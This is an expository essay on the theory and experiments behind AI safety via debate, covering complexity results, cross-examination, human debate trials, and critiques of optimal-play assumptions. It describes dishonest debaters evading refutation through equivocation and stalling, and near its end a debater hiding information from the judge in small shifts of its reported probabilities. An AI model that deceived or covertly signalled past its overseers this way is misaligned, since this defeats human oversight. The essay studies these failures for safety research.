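They also had a reason to think that training might find strong play, because systems had recently reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves. Self-play raises the difficulty gradually, since an untrained Alice only has to beat an untrained Bob, and each improvement on one side makes the other's task harder. In the 2019 interview, Irving recalled having considered one system that would explain answers and another that would explain the explanations, with no clear end to the series. The success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human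 Go players, suggested a solution. If each system looked for flaws in what the previous one said, the series would become a zero-sum game, a kind of problem machine learning already handled well.

Theorem 1 supports part of this case by showing that, for PSPACE problems, a suitable weak judge's feedback can favour true answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability, because the debater with the true answer can always earn the reward. If the feedback could never do this, better training methods would be no help. The theorem doesn't show that any practical training method will find a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

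### A challenger who sometimes chooses wrongly

In the debate about primes, Bob had to choose the right half four times. Suppose he chooses correctly with probability *p* in each of *k* rounds, and Alice knows the true counts. As in the midpoint game, she can give the true count for one half of every division, so a single wrong choice by Bob lets her win. Bob therefore exposes the lie with probability *p*ᵏ. At 90% per round, that probability is 66% for the four choices in the example, but it falls quickly in longer debates.

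| Bob's chance of choosing correctly in each round | 20 rounds | 40 rounds | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 1.5% | less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 82% |

Twenty rounds are enough for the primes up to about a million, and 40 for those up to about a trillion. To win 95% of the 40-round debates, Bob can make no more than about one wrong choice in 780. With 200 rounds, the limit is about one in 3,900. The maximum error rate is inversely proportional to the length of the debate, so a challenger who nearly always chooses correctly can still be very far from optimal over a whole game.

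The value of *p* has to measure how well Bob does against Alice. Testing him on randomly chosen ranges could overestimate it, because Alice will place her lies where he finds them hardest to detect. Averaging over questions can underestimate how often he wins. If Bob understands nine questions in ten perfectly and guesses on the tenth, he makes the right first choice 95% of the time. Raising 0.95 to the 40th power gives him a 13% chance of winning a long debate, but he actually wins 90% of them.

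"Nearly optimal" can also describe a strategy for the whole debate. Suppose Bob could raise his chance of winning by at most five percentage points by changing his strategy. If Alice's claim is false, he has a strategy that wins every time, so he must already be winning at least 95% of the time. An approximate Nash equilibrium in this sense preserves nearly all of the theorem's guarantee, but only if the winning strategy is among those Bob could switch to. If he can't compute the true counts in feasible time, there may be no feasible change that helps him, and he can lose almost every debate while at an equilibrium among feasible strategies.

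Rerunning the debate can make up for a low success rate. Li and colleagues do this in a different protocol, where Bob chooses at random which part of an argument to dispute. If he has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part at each of five levels, the chances multiply, as in *p*ᵏ, and he exposes the lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024. They repeat the debate enough times to make at least one success very likely. An honest Alice who plays correctly never loses in their protocol, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim.

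The same method works for counting primes if the errors in different runs are independent. If Bob has a 90% chance of succeeding in each round, he wins about 1.5% of 40-round debates, and 200 runs give him about a 95% chance of winning at least once. But an honest Alice must then win all 200 debates. If she loses 1% of debates by mistake, she has an 87% chance of losing at least one, in which case the judge will reject a true claim. Reruns therefore compensate for an unreliable challenger only if the honest defender is very reliable. They are also impractical if Bob has to guess, because his chance of winning a 40-round debate is then about one in a trillion.

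### What the 2018 authors left open

Theorem 1 gives only limited support to Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the debate about primes, anyone can state a false total, but Bob needs to know the true counts to be sure of refuting it. The theorem guarantees that a refutation exists, and its debaters can always find it because they have unlimited computation. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flaw in an argument may take much more computation than producing the argument, which is a serious obstacle for any real debater.

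Irving and colleagues hope that three more things hold if the central claim is true. Both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by many small adjustments, would find approximate equilibria and stay near them. The resulting debaters would also be about as strong as systems trained without safety measures. None of this follows from Theorem 1, which concerns the value of a game and not how debaters learn to play it.

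Irving and colleagues recognise that no practical system can play optimally, so the question is how debaters behave when they are close to optimal. They hope such debaters would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not deliberately misleading the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument". Even a high rate of correct verdicts wouldn't show that the debaters are honest, because a debater could defend the right answer with misleading statements. Irving and colleagues expect much to depend on the judge's instructions, especially on whether the judge gives more credit for a better argument or for pointing out a flaw.

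They also expected that theorists could add randomness to the model and analyse approximately optimal play. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) did this for a different protocol. Its guarantee covers approximate Stackelberg equilibria, in which one debater commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

Training might also approach honest play and then move away from it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters first learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no practice at refuting lies and forget how. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Before that happens, the debates may look exactly like optimal play because both sides give true answers, but a winning strategy has to work against every opponent, including liars that no longer appear in training.

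One remedy is to keep earlier versions of the debaters and continue to train against them. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, though later versions did not. Irving and colleagues note that a pool doesn't always prevent cycles. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. In 2018 they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They also warned in their announcement of the proposal that there was no guarantee of optimal play or correct statements.

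People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so the plan is to train a model to predict their verdicts and use it for most debates. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said this assumes judging is easier than debating. If the model had to reach human level before it could judge well, its developers would first have to align the judge by some other method. Irving also described the steps from "telling the truth is the best way to win" to an aligned system as "large assumptions".

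In theory, the honest debater can always direct the debate to the flawed part of an opponent's argument. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Writeup* that honest debaters couldn't reliably do this in informal debates between people in 2019. The dishonest debater could often avoid a precise answer and move the discussion to another point, and even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right verdict.

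## 2019 and 2020: cross-examination and NEXP

In the game behind the 2018 theorem, every claim has one exact meaning, which isn't true of human arguments. When Barnes and colleagues tested debate with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by changing what their words meant. To address this, the team added cross-examination, which in theory raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Cross-examination also demands more of the debaters, and the resulting game may have no equilibrium.

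### The physics debates

Two people who understood a question well stood in for AI systems. One defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who didn't know the subject had to choose between them. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

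The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with a debate. They had begun with a weaker test, showing short debates to crowd workers and comparing their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing or only a single explanation. But a small gain over a baseline wouldn't show that honesty has the systematic advantage in people's debates that it has in the theory. The crowd workers also rushed, but using more careful judges did not solve the problem.

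In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but stalled by asking what "varying" meant, and added a new question to take over the discussion. Dishonest debaters could also divide a problem in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that division.

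Barnes and colleagues therefore imposed a structure closer to the theorem's. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters and objects to the other's claims. Each debater then concedes or challenges every objection. The next round is about one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

### Words with two meanings

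Breaking an argument into small pieces strips away context, which made ambiguity worse. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably in so few characters.

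The debate about primes up to 20 can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Alice supports her false total by claiming there are five primes up to 10, three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each count is correct on some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice.

Bob could ask whether "between" includes 5. But when a concept takes more text to define than the judge can read, some ambiguity remains however the debaters use their space. Barnes and colleagues give a formal counterpart, a computation that runs for exponentially many steps and whose state is larger than the whole transcript. In the midpoint game, Alice had to name the machine's exact state halfway through, but she can only describe a state this large.

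Bob can handle the first round because the start and the claimed end are definite. He can ask for one bit where the midpoint reached from the start differs from the midpoint that leads to the claimed end. But after two rounds, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch may be vague. Exponentially many exact midpoints may then fit some reading of the first state, and exponentially many may fit some reading of the last, even though none fits both. Bob can't find the faulty half with polynomially many questions. Ordinary debate has to fail somewhere on such problems if they lie outside PSPACE, because backward induction over a polynomial-length transcript needs only polynomial memory.

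### Questioning a copy

Under the new rules, a debater can write a question about any earlier statement by the opponent. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after making that statement, answers without seeing anything that came later. The questioner can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning, so it takes none of the judge's time.

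In the example about primes, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" with inequality signs. If the copy excludes 5, the second count is false, because only 7 remains. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap and Alice can't add their counts. If different copies give different definitions, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

A copy might also refuse to answer or reject every definition offered. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could rephrase the question and then quote the evasions. A debater who won't commit to a claim should also be unable to rely on it later. The researchers still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

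A language model is easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that removing messages from the model's context is enough, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the step as erasing the opponent's memory. Human debaters need a substitute. One option is to return to the earlier round whenever an answer is surprising, fix the answer and replay the debate, but this works only if both sides act in good faith.

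Another option uses teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. When a debater is under suspicion, their absent partner later answers the same question, working from the earlier part of the transcript. The challenger's partner wins the debate by correctly guessing which answer came from whom. The researchers had not tried this. A reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no success rate.

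### How copies reach NEXP

Suppose Alice claims to have given each of 1,025 people their own locker from a row of 1,024. If Bob asks her about two people together, she can always name two different lockers. He does better to ask one copy of Alice about the first person and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so both, like the second prover in the 1991 protocol, in effect answer from one fixed list. Two people on that list must share a locker. If Bob knows the list, he asks about those two, and the judge sees the same locker number twice.

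The same idea works for Succinct-SAT, a NEXP-complete problem. A short program describes an exponentially long logical formula, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. If each variable has a 100-bit name, the assignment can have about 10³⁰ entries. With clauses of three variables, a debate can go as follows:

1. Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists, and the game saves a copy of her at this point.
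2. Bob names one clause.
3. The judge runs the short program to see which three variables the clause contains.
4. The judge asks three fresh copies of Alice for one value each.
5. Alice wins if the three values make the clause true.

If her claim is true, Alice can choose a satisfying assignment in advance, and her copies' answers will satisfy any clause. If it is false, whatever assignment her copies use violates some clause, and Bob can name it. To check the clause, the judge runs one short program and reads three bits.

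Alice's copies might also randomize their answers. Bob can then assign each variable its more likely value, and this assignment must violate some clause. When the judge asks about that clause, each copy gives the more likely value with probability at least one-half, so all three give the violating values with probability at least one-eighth. If the judge repeats the questions with 40 fresh sets of copies, a lying Alice wins with probability at most (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 0.5%. An honest Alice with a fixed assignment still wins every time.

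Barnes and colleagues consider a version with the oversized computation. They assume that, for every bit of every state, Alice's early copies favour one value more than half the time. Bob can then treat the favoured values as a complete record of the computation and use midpoints to narrow the dispute to a single step, where only a few bits matter. If Alice repeats her copies' values for those bits, the step is visibly wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks early copies for that bit until an answer contradicts her. This covers EXP when the machine is deterministic, and including a nondeterministic machine's choices in the record extends it to NEXP.

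Barnes and colleagues refer to a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*, for the full proof. A reader who found the document hard to parse asked for a statement in standard terms. The "without secrets" condition in the title matters because the argument breaks down if Alice's copies can hide a shared plan from Bob.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) use "cross-examination" for a weaker method, in which one debater finds a wrong step in the other's written-out computation. This method uses no copies and leaves debate at PSPACE, apart from a short hint that may depend on the length of the input.

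### NEXP at least

The argument shows that debate with cross-examination can solve every problem in NEXP, but leaves open whether it can also solve problems outside NEXP. Hubinger (2020) makes the same point in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, describing this and similar proofs as lower bounds.

If both debaters can question each other's copies, the game can probably solve problems outside NEXP. The roles can then be reversed, with Bob committing to a huge object and Alice looking for the flaw. The game can therefore also solve every problem in coNEXP, the class whose "no" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. If it could solve only problems in NEXP, NEXP and coNEXP would be equal, which most complexity theorists don't expect.

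Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, had proved the exact NEXP result for the related game with a forgetful "yes" player. If only the "no" player forgets, the game captures coNEXP instead. For two forgetful players, Feigenbaum reports only an "almost-tight" characterisation. The upper bound with one forgetful player holds because an algorithm can guess that player's exponentially large plan and then compute the other's best reply in exponential time.

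These exact results don't transfer directly to cross-examination. Feigenbaum and colleagues let each player draw a complete plan at random before the game and keep it secret, whereas the OpenAI argument rules out secrets.

### What the honest debater has to know

An honest Alice has to find a satisfying assignment with perhaps 10³⁰ entries, and an honest Bob has to find the flaw in an assignment that size. Polynomial memory was enough for optimal play in the PSPACE game, but it can't be enough here unless NEXP equals PSPACE. If Alice could compute any entry of her assignment in polynomial memory, an algorithm could do the same and check every clause in turn, without a debate.

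In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that the extension to NEXP needed unbounded debaters and called their earlier hope based on it "overly optimistic". They had since found that some arguments were too long for either debater to check.

Even with unlimited computation, Bob couldn't work out which assignment Alice has chosen. In the locker debate, she could have chosen any of a vast number of lists, each flawed in different places. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows, including how the other's copies will answer. If the copies answer at random, they assume Bob knows the probabilities.

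A reader objected that if two copies of one person raced to solve different puzzles, each would think only about their own and wouldn't know what the other had worked out, even if they could see the other's puzzle. Someone replied that a single network could play both sides and share its internal activations, but was unsure about this detail. The objection matters for real systems because two debaters with the same weights can still have different thoughts.

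Alice's copies must also be unable to coordinate secretly. Suppose they share a secret random number and use it to choose a list in which exactly one pair of people shares a locker. Bob doesn't know which of the 524,800 possible pairs it is. If he first questions copies about 100 people, he has about a 1% chance of finding both members of the pair. With exponentially many people, his chance would be negligible. The 1991 two-prover protocol protects the judge against secret plans of this kind, but it doesn't relativise.

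Honest copies need to coordinate too, because a true claim may have many satisfying assignments and all of Alice's copies must use the same one. They can do this with a fixed rule, such as using the first assignment in alphabetical order. Random errors are harder to avoid. If an honest copy answers wrongly 5% of the time, and Bob can ask ten times and show the judge the worst answer, he will get at least one wrong answer about 40% of the time.

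### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game had no equilibria. Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. A team loses if its members play different moves, and teammates can't coordinate without the other team knowing. A team that always plays rock loses to paper. If its members choose at random, they match a third of the time, and a team that sticks to one move beats them in seven games out of nine.

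Mixtures between these extremes don't help. Whatever one team does, the other has a reply that wins more often than it loses. In any pair of strategies, at least one team is not ahead and could get ahead by switching, so no pair is stable. If teammates could secretly agree on a random move, the game would have the usual equilibrium, with each move played a third of the time.

The locker debate has the same problem, because each side can beat any fixed strategy of the other. Once Alice's copies settle on a list, Bob has a reply that wins every time. Once Bob settles on a way of choosing pairs, even a random one, Alice can put the shared locker where he is least likely to look and win at least 524,799 debates out of 524,800. With only 1,024 people, Alice's claim could be true. If it were, she would have a list that wins against any strategy of Bob's, so there would be an equilibrium.

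Optimal play therefore means different things for true and false claims. For a true claim, Alice has a winning strategy in the same sense as in the PSPACE theorem. For a false one, Bob has a winning reply to each list, but he may have no single strategy that works against all of them. The NEXP theorem remains correct if it measures the best result that Alice can guarantee when Bob knows her strategy and can reply to it:

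max over Alice's strategies of (min over Bob's replies of Alice's chance of winning)

In the Succinct-SAT debate, this is 1 if a satisfying assignment exists and at most about 0.5% otherwise. If Bob has to commit first, the result for a false claim can be completely different, as in the locker example.

Game theorists had already encountered this difficulty. A debater whose copies can't see one another's answers resembles a player who forgets earlier moves. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) notes that a zero-sum game with such players may have no equilibrium when they randomise separately at each move, and that deciding whether it has one is NP-hard. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines the quantity above as the behavioural max-min value and explains that a strategy achieving it need not be part of an equilibrium.

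There are two ways to restore an equilibrium in the locker debate. The first is to allow secret random plans, which Feigenbaum treats as essential in her framework. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium when players can use them, but such a plan is what lets Alice hide the shared locker. The second is for Bob to question copies about everyone on the list before he chooses a pair, which would give him a true winning strategy. In a debate about Succinct-SAT, that could take 10³⁰ questions, but the rules for people allow about ten.

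The lack of a single winning strategy also affects the instructions to the judge. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. They argue that if honesty then beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, optimal play will be honest, however the judge treats a debate between two liars. This follows if one honest strategy beats all the dishonest ones, but not if the honest debater needs a different strategy for each liar and has to know in advance which one it faces.

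In training, Bob might learn to expose the flaw in Alice's current list, and Alice would then learn to move the flaw. Barnes and colleagues thought the game might make training unstable because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others. They also worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give the debaters no incentive to become slightly more honest, which could make honest strategies that win hard to learn.

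### Pointers

A further extension, pointers, removes the limit on the size of the objects that debaters can discuss. A pointer is a short label for a text of any length, which can itself contain pointers, so a person can work with an enormous text by opening only the part that matters. Hubinger uses pointers to represent a computer's memory as a chain of cells, each pointing to its neighbours. A person can then carry out one step of a computation by changing a few labels, however large the memory is. With optimal models, this method can solve every decidable problem, meaning every problem that some program always answers correctly after finitely many steps. Hubinger proved this for two related training schemes: amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult that model, and market making, in which one model predicts a person's final opinion while another looks for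 arguments that would change it. Competing debaters with pointers can solve at least the same problems. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Demaine and Heroor, 2014) describes a similar jump in team games. When players have imperfect information, games with a bounded number of moves are in NEXP, but games with no bound are undecidable, so no program can always determine who wins.

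## 2019 to 2022: what a result about optimal play shows

Hubinger's proofs about pointers come from a 2020 catalogue that ranks proposals for training safe AI by the complexity classes they can reach. The catalogue applies the reasoning of the 2018 debate theorem to alternatives to debate. It also started a dispute about whether such results are relevant to the systems people train.

### Correct at the optimum

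In the catalogue, a polynomial-time algorithm stands in for the person who supervises training. It can solve every problem in P but nothing harder, and it can ask the model questions during training. The models and the training process can be arbitrarily powerful. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the supervisor has a strategy under which every model that is optimal for the training objective answers all of the problem's questions correctly.

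A follow-up post revised the ranking:

| Class | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating the supervisor |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Amplification, market making, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| All decidable problems | Amplification and market making, with pointers |

The entries are lower bounds. Amplification and recursive reward modelling (training models to help people evaluate other models' work) were first listed at PSPACE. Hubinger raised both entries after finding a better proof, although the proposals had not changed. The entry for ordinary debate can't rise, because PSPACE is also its upper bound.

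The proof for amplification relies heavily on the model being optimal. Suppose the supervisor wants to know whether a machine accepts after 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps. It asks the model for the machine's state at the last step. To work out the right answer for any step, the supervisor asks the model about the machine's state and a few memory cells one step earlier, then calculates a single step. Each question is short, because a step number has at most 31 digits. An optimal model always gives the answer the supervisor would have worked out this way. It is therefore right about the start, which makes it right about the first step, and so on to the last.

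Suppose the model gets step 1,000 wrong but matches the supervisor's calculation everywhere else. Every later answer may then be wrong, because each builds on the one before. The model differs from the supervisor on only one question in 10³⁰, so no average measure of training error would distinguish it from an optimal model.

Hubinger stresses that even if optimal play gives the correct answer, the supervisor may not be able to verify it. A factor proves that a number is composite, no matter who found it or how they played. In a midpoint debate, by contrast, the one step that the judge checks is good evidence for the whole claim only if the challenger would have found any false step. Barnes made this point in an interview with Filan (2021), saying that a transcript is convincing only if we assume that the unchallenged claims were true. As one reader of the catalogue put it, the theorems reduce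 trusting the model to trusting that it has reached the optimal equilibrium.

### Can anyone build an optimal debater?

Another reader argued that nobody could ever have grounds for that trust:

1. People can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, amplification and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So people can't build machines that play the equilibrium strategies.
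4. Existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about equilibrium strategies.
5. So those arguments do not establish the safety of any system that people build by these methods.

For ordinary debate, step 2 assumes that P and PSPACE differ, but with cross-examination it doesn't need that assumption. Step 2 isn't true of every form of debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a later protocol in which the debaters need only polynomial time.

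Step 1 is false if read literally, because a laptop with enough time and memory can solve any decidable problem, including many outside P. The reader explained that "can" meant "can in practice", which makes step 1 a claim about how the work grows with the size of the question. Quantum computers may be an exception, since they can factor large numbers efficiently and nobody knows how to do that in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. The argument still works with a slightly larger class in place of P, because PSPACE includes everything a quantum computer can do efficiently and is probably larger.

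Once step 1 is about growth, step 3 can only mean that no machine plays optimally at every size in feasible time, though one may still do so at the sizes that matter. In the debate about primes, the counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of up to *n* bits. At 80 bits that is about 10¹² steps, or 18 minutes at a billion steps per second. A debater could make a new count in each of the 80 rounds and play a perfect game in about a day. At 200 bits, a single count would take 40 trillion years on the same machine. Growth rates therefore limit what people can do with finite questions only above some size, and knowing a problem's complexity class isn't enough to find that size.

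Some readers replied that the complexity classes were only an analogy. Irving and colleagues had replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to gain intuition, so "P" should stand for whatever the judge can do. Step 1 then becomes the claim that people can't build machines that solve problems people can't solve, which is much less plausible. The objector answered that Hubinger's definitions are literal. If the supervisor can solve every problem in P and machines can solve only problems in P, no machine can do more than its supervisor, so one of these two assumptions must be dropped.

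The defender of the analogy gave up the assumption about people. A person can solve any logical formula with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is NP-complete, and can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. Another reader described how machines could outdo people on a problem that is in P. People may have no good method for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, while an AI system may write a fast program that does it. The problem was hard only because nobody had written the program, but a judge might still need help to check the result.

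This reply does weaken step 1, but if P no longer means polynomial time, the theorem no longer measures how much debate extends what the judge can decide. It still describes how two opponents narrow a large disagreement down to a small one. The defender accepted this, and found the debate proof more persuasive than those for amplification because people expect real debates to narrow disagreements, while nobody expects amplification to simulate a computer one step at a time.

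The same reader compared the debate theorem to a convergence proof for a reinforcement learning algorithm. Such a proof shows that the algorithm would reach the best strategy with unlimited data and computation, and engineers reasonably prefer to start from an algorithm that has one, even though real training is limited in both. The comparison overstates the debate theorem, which shows that the best strategy gives the right answer but not that any learning procedure reaches it. The theorem is still useful, because if the best strategy were to lie, better training would eventually make the system worse.

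Hubinger accepted the gist of the objection but didn't think it necessarily counted against the proposals. The objection means researchers need guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. Barnes suggested to Filan that such guarantees might start from how often judges make mistakes and how often dishonest debaters find something to exploit.

Hubinger's answer does not refute step 5 for the theorems available in 2020. The conclusion concerns only what the arguments establish, so trained debaters could still be safe, or play well enough, for reasons that no theorem yet covered.

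### A judge chosen in advance

The dispute over P is about the debaters. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, assume perfect debaters and start from the judge instead. In their framework, a designer can choose the question, the rules and the rewards, but not the possible states of the world or the checks a judge can carry out. They call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer in every possible state of the world.

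Their simplest version is feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, or features, and both debaters know all of them. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features. Each debater gives an answer, and they take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly after each revelation, and ends with an estimate. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins, and the margin is how much closer it is. Debaters reveal only true features, because the judge can check one feature and would punish a lie that the opponent pointed out.

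If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose the question is whether all 20 critical parts of an aircraft are sound, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. All 20 are sound, and both debaters know it. The judge gives each part an even chance of being sound, independently of the others, so the initial probability of a yes is about one in a million. The debate lasts ten rounds. A debater who argues for yes can reveal ten sound parts, while the opponent brings up irrelevant facts such as the colour of the seats. Ten parts remain unknown, so the judge's final estimate of the probability of a yes is 1 in 1,024.

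Perfect debaters foresee this. The only optimal answer is about 0.001, so both give it, although they know that the truth is 1. A debater who answered truthfully would lose by almost the largest possible margin. The judge's estimate would end at 3% with 15 rounds, 50% with 19, and 100% with 20. If the judge instead began by thinking each part 99% likely to be sound, the estimate in the ten-round debate would end at about 90%.

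The same judge correctly assesses an aircraft with a broken part, because the honest debater reveals that part and the judge's estimate drops to zero. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

None of this contradicts the 2018 theorem, which allows different rules. Under those rules, Alice could claim that all 20 parts are sound, and Bob would have to name a broken one. The judge would inspect only that part, find it sound and declare Alice the winner. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical for debate, but their simple model leaves them out. Their judge also ignores the debaters' motives. A shrewder judge might infer that an opponent who discusses the seats has no broken part to show. The inference is weaker if the opponent might not know about a broken part.

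Debate fails differently on other questions. Suppose the debaters have ten rounds to argue about whether an odd number of 11 switches are on. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until all 11 are known. The honest debater can reveal only ten and the opponent won't reveal the last, so the optimal answer is 50%, which is wrong whether the number is odd or even. If the judge instead believes that nearly all the switches are off, the estimate swings from one extreme to the other whenever a debater reveals one that is on, and the last speaker has the advantage.

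Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest reversing the speaking order as a test. If this changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't leading the judge to the truth. Passing the test proves little, though, because in the aircraft debate the order makes no difference and the judge still ends up almost certain of a falsehood.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that has a solution. In the aircraft debate, they could cite a maintenance record of a crack, and the opponent would have to answer with the later record of its repair. If an honest debater needs six of ten turns to make a case, answering five such problems leaves too few turns to make it.

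Debate does better when arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and measure an argument's strength by how many times it doubles the odds. The case for yes has one argument of strength 3 and four of strength 1. The case for no has two of strength 2. All the evidence together gives odds of 8 to 1 for yes, or 89%. Each debater's best strategy is simply to use the strongest arguments available:

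| Rounds | Strength for yes | Strength for no | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 89% |

The estimate is right once both sides have used all their evidence, but a second round makes it worse. In general, the error depends on how much stronger one side's unused evidence is than the other's. If the debaters lead with their best arguments, the judge can put an upper limit on this error in advance, because no unused argument is stronger than the last one used.

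A debate can also reach an accurate answer early if a few features matter most. Kovařík and Carey consider questions in which each feature can matter only half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. After 100 rounds, the error is at most about 0.1% of the answer's possible range, even if infinitely many features are relevant.

### From the theorem to a working debate

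Five separate inferences lead from the 2018 theorem to the claim that debate will find the truth in practice:

1. *From a judge built for the problem to a given person.* The aircraft debate shows how perfect play can mislead a judge whom nobody designed for the question. People are also unpredictable, unlike the theorem's judge, and this gives a losing debater a reason to gamble. If a judge believes wild claims one time in five, a debater with no other hope can gain a 20% chance of winning by making one. Kovařík and Carey expect losing debaters to complicate the game on purpose, as losing Go players do.

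2. *From a formal yes-or-no problem to an open question.* Whether a new policy will do more good than harm has no agreed final check, and predicting its effects might require simulating much of the world. In 2022 a critic of debate imagined a judge from 1800 who has to decide whether a time traveller played a video game that morning. Replies persuaded the critic that the judge need not understand electricity, and only has to find the true account more plausible than its rival. People may be able to judge in this way, but the theorem gives no support for it, because its judge calculates and never weighs plausibility.

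3. *From unbounded to feasible debaters.* Filan asked Barnes whether the hardness of these classes means that nobody can efficiently train good debaters. Barnes called the assumption of unbounded computation "totally unreasonable" and restated the theorem for problems whose answers both debaters know. Even that isn't enough. If someone tells Bob that there are eight primes up to 20, he knows that Alice's total of nine is false, but not which of her two counts to dispute.

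4. *From optimal to nearly optimal play.* With 20 rounds, perfect play in the aircraft debate leads to the truth, but an honest debater who wastes one turn leaves the judge at 50%. In the five-round debate about pros and cons, wasting one turn on the yes side costs only the weakest argument and leaves the judge at 80% instead of 89%. The cost of a small mistake depends on the question.

5. *From an equilibrium that exists to one that training finds.* At any equilibrium of the theorem's game, the debater with the right answer wins, so reaching one would be enough, but whether training does so is a matter for experiment. In other games, even reaching an equilibrium may not settle the answer. When the judge's estimate swings from one extreme to the other, every answer between 0 and 1 is optimal.

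One of Barnes's examples shows how the limits on real debaters matter. A debater might falsely claim that a 2,048-bit number has no factors, because the opponent can't name any. Filan pointed out that a fast test can show a number is composite without finding its factors, so the opponent could still expose the lie. An honest debater with limited computation needs a feasible way to refute a false claim, but it doesn't have to be the obvious one.

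In the other example, a model relies on a rule of thumb that worked well throughout its training. In theory, Alice can state how often the rule worked on each half of the training data and Bob can dispute one of the figures, but neither remembers the data. Barnes concluded that people would need to combine debate with another method to learn everything a model knows.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater could influence the judge on a subject unrelated to the debate. Holland and colleagues study a protocol in which a debater reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can shift each report slightly up or down and still win, and the pattern of shifts can carry information about the unrelated subject. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

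### Reading too much or too little into the theorems

Clear published examples of overreading are scarce, and most are single sentences that leave out a condition. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to its 2019 interview with Irving suggested that debate's zero-sum form may make it a powerful way to seek the truth, though it also quoted the original caveat that whether debate works is an empirical question. In their 2026 introduction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debate with unbounded debaters and a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. They don't mention optimal play there, but their formal definition requires it.

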